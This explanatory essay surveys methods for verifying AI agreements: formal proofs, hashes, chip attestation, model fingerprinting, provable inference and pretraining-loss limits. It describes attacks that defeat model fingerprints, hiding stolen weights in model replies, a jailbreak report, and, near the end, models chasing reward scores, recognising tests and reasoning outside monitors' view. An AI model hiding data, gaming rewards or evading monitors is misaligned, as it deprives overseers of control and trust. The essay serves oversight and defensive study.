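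No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever issue the command "fire". For any program A, one can write a new program that runs A, blocking any commands A issues, and then issues "fire". The new program issues "fire" if and only if A finishes. A checker that worked on every program would therefore reveal whether A finishes, whatever A is, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

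The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but people can still prove facts about a particular program. A checker can also return "don't know", and an agreement could ban any program that gets that result. Owners would then have to write software simple enough to check. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about the file itself, such as its length or hash. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so in principle someone could test every case, but the number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits.

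Proofs avoid this enormous search. Programmers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. They then prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, much as a geometry proof covers all triangles without measuring any. Computer scientists call this formal verification, a different sense of the word from verifying a treaty. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if an AI model writes a nonsensical proof, it does no harm, because the checker will reject it.

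Writing the proofs used to take far more work than writing the program. For seL4, the core of an operating system, experts needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Such proofs now take much less work, as Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in them, showed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries already had tests that fed them huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and then proved, for 239 entry points, that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash. It wrote about 180 million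 lines of proof, and a separate program called Rocq checked them, as RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* recounts. The work also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the no-crash guarantee applies only to a modelled computing environment. A program can also do something forbidden without crashing.

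Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proved more ambitious properties in November. *AlphaProof Code* (2026), by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, describes how AI agents proved that machine code built from the messaging app Signal's own library protects messages in specified ways, for example by keeping old messages secret if an intruder later breaks into a phone. This took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). To check that the method could recognise faulty code, the researchers restored two old bugs, and the system proved both versions insecure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

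The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to read and trust only the 26,000 lines of specification and machine model. An inspection team could manage that, but mistakes in those lines would do the most damage, because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs have become easy to produce, the difficulty now lies in choosing the specification and the model.

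Errors can also lie outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a compression program that had a correctness proof in the language Lean and found a memory error in the Lean software it ran on. Proof checkers have had bugs too. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers guard against this by writing several versions of a checker independently, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake in each.

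Proof is therefore most useful for a rule that negotiators can state exactly, such as "The program never releases a weapon without a message signed by the operator." A rule that the program must not be a cyber weapon is not exact enough, because whether it is one depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

### Matching the code to the machine

A proof about a file applies to a machine only if the machine runs that file. Inspectors can check this by comparing hashes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a single line of letters and digits. In practice nobody can find two files with the same hash. Nor can anyone guess a secret program and confirm the guess by its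 hash, because a program is far too long to guess, unlike the short descriptions of flaws in ExTRUST. An inspector can therefore keep the hash as a record of the program without keeping a copy of it.

The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit when stored on a computer, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, respectively.

The inspector has to calculate the hash on trusted equipment, since a dishonest machine could display the approved hash. The hash also has to be of the compiled program, because that is the version the machine runs. Inspectors read source code, and compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. A compiler may insert the time of day, for instance, or combine the parts in a different order. Programmers have developed reproducible builds to remove these differences. The inspector reads the source code, compiles it on a separate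 computer with the same tools and settings, and checks that the result has the same hash as the installed program.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic objection in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to change a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this change, so Thompson added a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of the compiler and the login program would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler would carry the changes and every new login program would accept the password.

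Reproducible builds do not solve this problem, because two people who use the same corrupt compiler will get the same corrupt file. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later worked out a test in which an inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile that source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit. If it contains Thompson's tricks, the files will differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains them too.

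The proofs by Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer another way around Thompson's objection. They apply to the machine code itself, so a compromised compiler cannot add anything after the proof. But they still require trust in the processor, and Thompson warned that tampering gets harder to detect the closer it is to the hardware.

### After the inspectors leave

Suppose an inspector approves a drone's control program on 1 March, records its hash and returns on 1 September. Between visits, the owner can replace the program within minutes. The table shows what the inspector would learn from the two visits alone, and what a trustworthy chip in the drone could add by reporting the hash of the running software at unpredictable times.

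| What the owner does | Hashes taken on the two visits | Reports from the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one bit before the March visit | The check fails. | The check fails. |
| Installs another program on 2 March and leaves it there | The check fails in September. | The next report reveals the swap. |
| Installs another program on 2 March and restores the approved one on 31 August | Both checks succeed. | Any report in between reveals the swap. |
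| Runs another program in a second, undeclared drone | Both checks succeed. | The reports show nothing wrong. |

Such a report is called an attestation. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key. When the machine starts, permanent code in the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip combines these hashes into a single value:

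new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Software that loads later cannot erase an earlier entry, because the chip only adds to the value. To check the machine, the inspector sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with the value, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm the signature is genuine. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. Engineers hope to use the same technique to report what AI chips are running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype, built by cryptographers, that proves which language model wrote a reply.

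Attestation requires the inspector to trust the chip instead of the owner. The inspector has to believe that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key, that the owner cannot extract the key in a laboratory, and that the chip is in the drone under inspection and not in a decoy beside it. Companies that rent computers from each other can often accept these assumptions. Rival states would find them harder to accept, because neither would want the other's chip in its weapons or trust a report from a chip the other had made.

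The chip's own software may also be faulty. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's models found a flaw in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip on which attestation depends. Before the developers fixed it, the flaw could have let that part run unapproved software, which might then have reported false hashes. Even without such a flaw, the hash describes a program only as it was when it loaded, so an intruder who takes control of the running program can change what it does without changing the reported hash.

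All of this relies on digital signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any signature method is affected. If one is, a forger could produce a false attestation or a false software update that passes every check. The companies said the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. An inspection system that may have to last for decades should therefore let the parties replace its signature method, which is difficult when a manufacturer has built the method permanently into a chip.

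Owners and inspectors can also make tampering more difficult or make it easier to detect. Seals show whether somebody has opened a case, and some chips erase their keys when sensors detect an intrusion. Mittelsteadt discusses scrambling the code so that inspectors could record and compare it without understanding it. However, he cites an American defence research agency's estimate that experts could undo the best scrambling in about a day.

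He also suggests attaching a sensor to measure the faint radio signals that electronics give off when they run code. After an inspection, the sensor would learn the normal patterns and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. In a study funded by the same agency, researchers detected malicious software this way more than 99 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that the method would work on a weapon in the field, where ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers could change the signals.

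### Slot machines

Casino regulators have long used hashes and seals to check software whose owners have an obvious reason to cheat. In states such as Nevada, the manufacturer must submit a new slot machine program for approval before a casino may install it. A laboratory examines the source code, tests the game and records the hash of the compiled program. Regulators' agents can later open a machine on the casino floor, calculate the hash with their own equipment and compare it with the approved one. Seals help show whether anyone has opened the machine in the meantime.

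The method works because the regulator sees the source code, decides which programs are legal, knows where the machines are and can inspect them without warning. A casino that refuses an inspection can lose its licence. No arms inspector has comparable powers over another country's weapons, and a state can hide an undeclared drone much more easily than a casino can hide a slot machine, because customers have to be able to find the machine.

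Even so, the casinos had to trust the inspectors. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board whose job was to look for flaws in gambling software, secretly altered some machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain sequence. A state that lets foreign specialists connect equipment to its weapons would have to worry that they might secretly alter the weapons.

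### Inspecting part of a weapon

In his paper, Mittelsteadt tries to reduce how much a state has to reveal. He considers rules about what AI may control in a weapon, such as a requirement that a human decide whether a drone fires. He argues that inspectors can check for a hidden forbidden program without seeing all of the drone's software. Because a drone has separate subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication and firing, he argues, inspectors need to see only those relevant to the rule.

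The owner would open these subsystems to inspection as "verification zones". The rest, including the operating system, would be "quarantine zones" that inspectors could not enter and would assume to contain AI. For the drone, the weapon-release system would be a verification zone and fuel management a quarantine zone. Inspectors would trace every connection that can carry a command to the weapon-release system. They could rule out AI control of the weapon if all commands came from a human operator through parts they had examined, but not if any command could come from a quarantine zone.

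The two kinds of zone might have no physical connection. Otherwise, all messages between them would have to pass through a checkpoint, a short program that blocks forbidden commands. For example, a checkpoint could let the navigation AI send target coordinates but never the instruction to fire. A checkpoint would be well suited to formal proof because it is small and its rule is easy to state exactly. The inspectors could then take the checkpoint's hash and use attestation to watch for changes.

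The scheme's weak point is the operating system, which Mittelsteadt would keep closed to inspectors because states guard it so carefully. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can usually change any program that runs on it, including a checkpoint. A safer design would put the checkpoint on its own processor and make that the only route to the weapon. Mittelsteadt accepts that few existing weapons have such clear divisions and expects states to introduce them gradually as they build new weapons. Even a perfect checkpoint could establish only that a person sent the command, not whether that person had thought about the decision or simply approved whatever the AI recommended.

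For states that refuse to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests looking for AI chips. If the weapon-release system has no AI chip and no connection to a part that does, AI probably does not control it. An inspector could check this by eye, which would reveal less of the design than reading the software. He describes this as a rough first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI programs, only more slowly, and a small drone may not need anything faster. The check has become less precise since 2021, because manufacturers now build AI circuits into the ordinary processors of many phones and laptops.

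## Can AI models be identified and their copies counted?

An AI model's weights are stored as a file, so inspectors can record a hash of them as they would for a drone's control program. This works well when the owner has promised not to change the file. But developers constantly alter their models, and any alteration changes the hash, even though most leave the model's abilities about the same.

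### What counts as one model

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a task, such as answering medical questions. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Merging blends the weights of two or more models. Each produces a new file, and Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that a hash cannot help trace a model once any weight has changed.

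An owner can also change the file without changing what the model does. The owner can reorder the units in a layer of a neural network, as long as the weights into and out of each unit move with it. A layer of 10,000 units has 10,000! possible orders, a number with more than 35,000 digits, and almost every one gives a file with a different hash.

Suppose a company trains one model, makes a compressed copy, fine-tunes ten versions for customers, and runs each of these 12 files on 50 groups of chips. Depending on the counting rule, the company has one model, 12 models or 600 running copies.

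| What counts as one model | Total | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A file with its own hash | 12 | Changing one bit in a copy raises the total to 13. |
| A family of files descended from one training run | 1 | The total stays at 1 if the company makes a thousand more versions. |
| A running copy | 600 | The company can start or stop copies within minutes. |

An arbitrary counting rule can still be useful, as New START's rule for bombers was. The model family is probably the best unit to count, because starting a new family takes a full training run, while the other totals can change in an afternoon. But inspectors could apply the rule only if they could tell which files belong to the same family.

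### Tracing a model's ancestry

Developers' own records are of little help in tracing which model was built from which. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and earlier research found that developers had listed no parent model for more than 60 percent of the models there. Researchers therefore look in the weights for signs that one model was derived from another.

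*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes one simple method for identifying models. Language models contain attention layers, which compute how the words in a text relate to each other. An analyst calculates the standard deviation of each layer's attention weights, which measures how widely they are spread. The values from the first layer to the last form a curve that keeps its shape through a good deal of further training. To compare two models, the analyst measures how closely their curves correlate.

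In July 2025 an anonymous group used such a comparison to argue that the Chinese company Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model made by its rival Alibaba. The correlation between the two models was 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and the analysis soon disappeared from the internet. Bin Adil and Aamir report that no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

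One tool for tracing a model to its parent combines four measures of similarity and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take 15 gigabytes to download. Its developers tested it on 15 published models with documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. The tool identified all 13 true parent-model pairs and made no false matches among the other 107. In a separate check, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original on one of the measures, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

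The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in model A, 0.30 in model B and 0.42 in the merged model. A blend of 60 percent A and 40 percent B would explain this, since 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42. A single weight could match by chance, so the tool fits the same proportions to about 500,000 weights. For one merged model whose proportions were published, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

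Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units, which defeats a weight-by-weight comparison. Thakur and Khoury's method withstands this. In each block of the network, they multiply the matrix of weights leading out of the units by the matrix leading into them. The product, *M*, is the same whatever order the units are in. Trained networks of this type share a pattern along the diagonal of *M* even when they are unrelated, so the researchers subtract the average diagonal entry:

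*R* = *M* − (tr *M* / *d*) *I*

Here tr *M* is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the number of rows, and *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, *R*, is specific to one training run and its descendants. Two models get a score based on how similar their *R* matrices are, which is close to 1 for relatives and close to 0 for unrelated models.

In tests on language models with about 30 million weights, every relative scored higher than every unrelated model. The relatives included compressed models and models with up to 70 percent of their weights removed. The method also correctly sorted ten full-size public models into three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated ones.

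Guaranteeing a low rate of false accusations is harder. The method declares two models related if their score is higher than that of every model in a set known to be independent. With *n* independent models for comparison, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1). Seven models therefore guarantee a rate of at most 12.5 percent, and guaranteeing 1 percent would take 99. The real rate is probably much lower. The independent models must also have the same number and size of layers as the suspect model. A state's most advanced model may have a design that nobody else uses, so there may be no suitable models to compare it with.

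Long further training can also weaken the evidence. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two older measures, one of which modelDNA uses, dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models. A newer fingerprint stayed close to 1 for all of them.

These comparisons generally require access to the weights. An owner can avoid that requirement by building a fingerprint, or watermark, into the model before releasing it. Typically the owner trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, and can later send the prompt to a suspicious online service to check for that reply. Ordinary alterations remove some of these marks but not others. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), the marks survived compression, and most also survived fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning completely erased one older kind of mark and that merging quickly erased two, while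 its own mark still worked nearly 100 percent of the time after merging.

Deliberate attacks are far more effective. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, designed attacks for a host who wants to avoid detection. The attacks got past all ten fingerprinting schemes they tried, and the models remained useful. A state hiding a model from inspectors would be such a host, and it would have no reason to put a mark in a model it had trained in secret. Tracing therefore can't reveal a model that inspectors haven't been shown, and is more useful for settling whether a model they can examine descends from a licensed or stolen one.

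### Thirteen minutes to copy a trillion weights

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transmit it in a little over 13 minutes. Rounding the weights to four bits halves the time. The copy works as well as the file it came from, and copying leaves no trace in the original.

A data centre can defend against the theft of a model's weights by limiting how much data it sends out. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days to leave. Rinberg credits the idea to a post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted such limits. The limits work because a model's weights are much larger than the text it writes. The arrangement resembles the single guarded gate at missile plants under START, except that it measures data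 leaving by cable rather than weighing what leaves by road.

The weak point in protecting a model's weights from theft is the model's replies, which the company can't easily restrict. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that inference servers output about a terabyte a day of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. A thief who hid stolen weights in 1 percent of that traffic could extract an entire trillion-weight model in 100 days.

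Someone could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in its replies, and one proposal is to check the replies for this hidden data. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A checker who knows the seed can work out which tokens the model was likely to choose, and tokens that encode pieces of a weights file would look extremely unlikely. Companies can also protect the weights inside the data centre. Anthropic describes "confidential inference", in which only servers that use attestation to prove they are trustworthy can read the encrypted data.

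These measures protect an owner from thieves. A treaty would also have to stop the owner from making extra copies, but the owner can raise the limit or carry the weights out on a drive. To prevent that, inspectors would have to put their own meter on every cable and search everyone who left the building.

None of this helps once a company has published the weights. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion weights that people can download from Hugging Face. At four bits each, downloading them over the same 10-gigabit connection would take under three minutes. Meta could delete its own copy without affecting the others, and nobody has a complete list of who has copies.

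### Copying the ability without the file

A rival may not need the weights, because it can use distillation, which means sending prompts to somebody else's model and training a new model on the replies. A million replies of 1,000 tokens each are about 4 gigabytes of English text, less than half a percent of the daily output that Rinberg and colleagues describe. The replies leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers, so a limit designed to keep a terabyte of weights inside would not stop them. The rival still needs chips to train the new model, which may not match the original in every respect.

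Methods that trace weights miss distillation, in which a model is trained to imitate another model's outputs. Thakur and Khoury trained small models this way, and their similarity scores were near zero, like those of unrelated models, because training had started from fresh weights. Bin Adil and Aamir likewise treat distillation as undetectable by any analysis of weights. Comparing how two models behave might reveal a resemblance, but that would not prove copying, because independently trained models can also behave alike. Under a rule that counted model families, a distilled model would count as a new family, even though much of its ability came from an existing model.

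### An export control that lasted 18 days

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public that week. It could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. An Associated Press report, carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

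The government acted after Amazon passed on a researcher's report of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models that had been on the market for months. Concern about distillation may also have played a part. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

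On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

It was never clear what the department regarded as the export. Reddie notes that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models through cloud services. Hoefer asks whether the exported item is the weights, inference or the capability. According to Mondaq, it was novel both to claim authority over an AI model and to treat access as an export.

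The controls took effect within hours because one company ran the models and obeyed the order. Customers could confirm that the service was off by trying to use it, but people outside Anthropic had no such test to confirm that no copy of the weights had gone elsewhere. For a model with published weights, there would have been no single company to send the order to.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

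Customers of an online service cannot see which model answers them, and a provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Inspectors would face the same problem if a company had promised to offer only models that had passed a safety test. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a prototype that is meant to solve this problem. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider first commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each reply. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal nothing about the weights.

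The commitment is a short value, calculated from the weights, that binds the provider to those exact weights. For Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-weight model used in the tests, the calculation took about 39 minutes. Each commitment covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the calculation.

The model then answers prompts, and the provider proves the replies afterwards in batches. For each reply, an AI chip processes the prompt and reply again and generates a proof that the committed weights produce those tokens. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, and the work of proving depends on this smaller number. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a proving speed of about 110 tokens a second on a single H100.

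To check a reply, the customer needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but no AI chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on one thread. The check fails if the text did not come from the committed model.

A check can be much shorter than the computation it covers because the checker tests polynomials at random points instead of repeating every step. Proof systems of this family, which blockchain networks also use, encode the record of a computation as polynomials, so that a false step produces a different polynomial from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree one million or less can agree at no more than a million points. If the checker tests one point chosen at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in 18 trillion.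 Cryptographic hashes fix the provider's data before the checker chooses the points, so the provider cannot tailor the data to them.

Generating FlashProve's proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as vLLM, a widely used inference program, needs to process the same text. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

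Inspectors could check a random sample of replies, as with New START's missiles. If a provider secretly used another model for 5 percent of replies, inspectors who later demanded proofs of 100 random replies would catch it more than 99 percent of the time.

A more serious limitation is that FlashProve covers only a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results. When two next tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and then everything that follows. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the researchers compared 192 floating-point replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's preferred token at every position. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept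 a looser check, which tolerates some deviations but does not establish how the text was generated.

FlashProve also assumes the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but many services add some randomness. It handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than in many real conversations. The proofs hide the weights but not the model's architecture.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a way to prove that services using ordinary floating-point arithmetic computed their replies correctly. The provider records the calculation as it happens and proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Reducing that share to 10 percent would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proofs. Song's main demonstration used a model with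 only 600 million weights, and the proof took 450 seconds of chip time.

A valid FlashProve proof establishes that the committed model, run according to the stated rules, produced the tokens that were checked. It does not cover any unchecked part of the reply. As Ticong points out, customers still need someone they trust to tell them which model the commitment belongs to. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so each new version needs its own commitment, and a regulator would have to decide each time whether it still counted as the approved model.

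Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to make companies serve only approved models, or to confirm that particular hardware is doing inference. The method suits the first use better because a proof covers the calculation and, as Song notes about the newer design, does not show which chip performed it. A proof also cannot show that no other copy of the model exists, so a company could prove every reply it sends to the public while running the same weights elsewhere for a customer who does not ask for proofs.

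## Can a model's capability be measured against a limit?

Even if inspectors can't determine how many models a company has, they might be able to measure what each one can do and compare the result with a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits in November 2026. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on how well a model predicts text and on other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard, and would then negotiate the next limit.

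The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests also depended on one measured number, but governments knew what a 150-kiloton explosion could do. It is much less clear what a model can do at a given value of Pachocki's measure.

### Pretraining loss

A language model gets most of its general ability from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. To see how well it has learned, developers run it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data. They record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is

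*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose the held-out text contains the three tokens "count", "the" and "missiles", and the model gave them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The logarithms are −1.39, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −2.30, so the loss *L* is 2.30 / 3, or about 0.77. If the model had given all three tokens a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, here about 2.15, which means that the model did as well as someone guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

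OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The table's third column assumes the losses use natural logarithms and converts each one into the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
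| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss values, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore guard against abilities that nobody has seen yet. His main argument for measuring loss is that it stays useful as models improve. By GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests developers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the loss could still fall.

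He also lists four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. And nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable, so equal falls in loss could reflect very unequal gains in ability. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, but an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it.

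Companies can make their figures comparable if they cooperate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a loss of 0.819. The losses were directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. But if one model's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and another's cuts it into 200, a loss of 0.80 per token for the first model is as good as 1.00 for the second, since both add up to 200 for the whole text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, therefore suggests reporting the loss in bits per byte, which would be about 0.29 for both models in this example.

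On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on superintelligence. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they suggested a measure but no number, deadline or arbiter, and gave governments no role.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly increase what a model can do without changing the pretraining loss. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

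Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a minimum level of capability but no maximum (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

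These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had almost stopped improving. Thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and that it has fallen substantially since GPT-5.3. Loss may therefore have tracked ability better in 2026 than in 2024. But a limit that covered only pretraining would give companies good reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could again gain ability without lowering the loss.

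Kaplan considers that shift dangerous in itself, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's recent automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that favoured small models with heavy later training could therefore make AI less safe. But Kaplan cautions that larger models recognise tests more often, so their lower scores may be partly misleading.

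### Making a model look worse

Companies usually want high test scores, but under a limit they would want their models to look weaker than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite.

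A developer could also evade the limit less obviously, by training a model with a loss of 0.70 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens would have a loss of 13.8, which would raise the average to about 0.83. The model would then meet a minimum loss of 0.80, although it predicted the other 99 tokens as well as before.

Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think competent auditors would probably catch flagrant cheating. The auditors would read the training code and data, and might train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Disputes over honest changes could be harder to settle. If a company adopts an unusual tokenizer or trains its models to predict several tokens at once, it may be unclear whether that counts as cheating.

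A limit on loss would also leave companies free to look for better training methods. Kaplan makes this point, and Lorica (2026) repeats it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues describe the result as an overhang, a stock of discoveries that nobody has used yet. A thief, or a company that broke the agreement, could use them to advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues also consider it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even an incomplete limit would gain time and others could add to it.

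Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies, and have companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. He partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring, accepting that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

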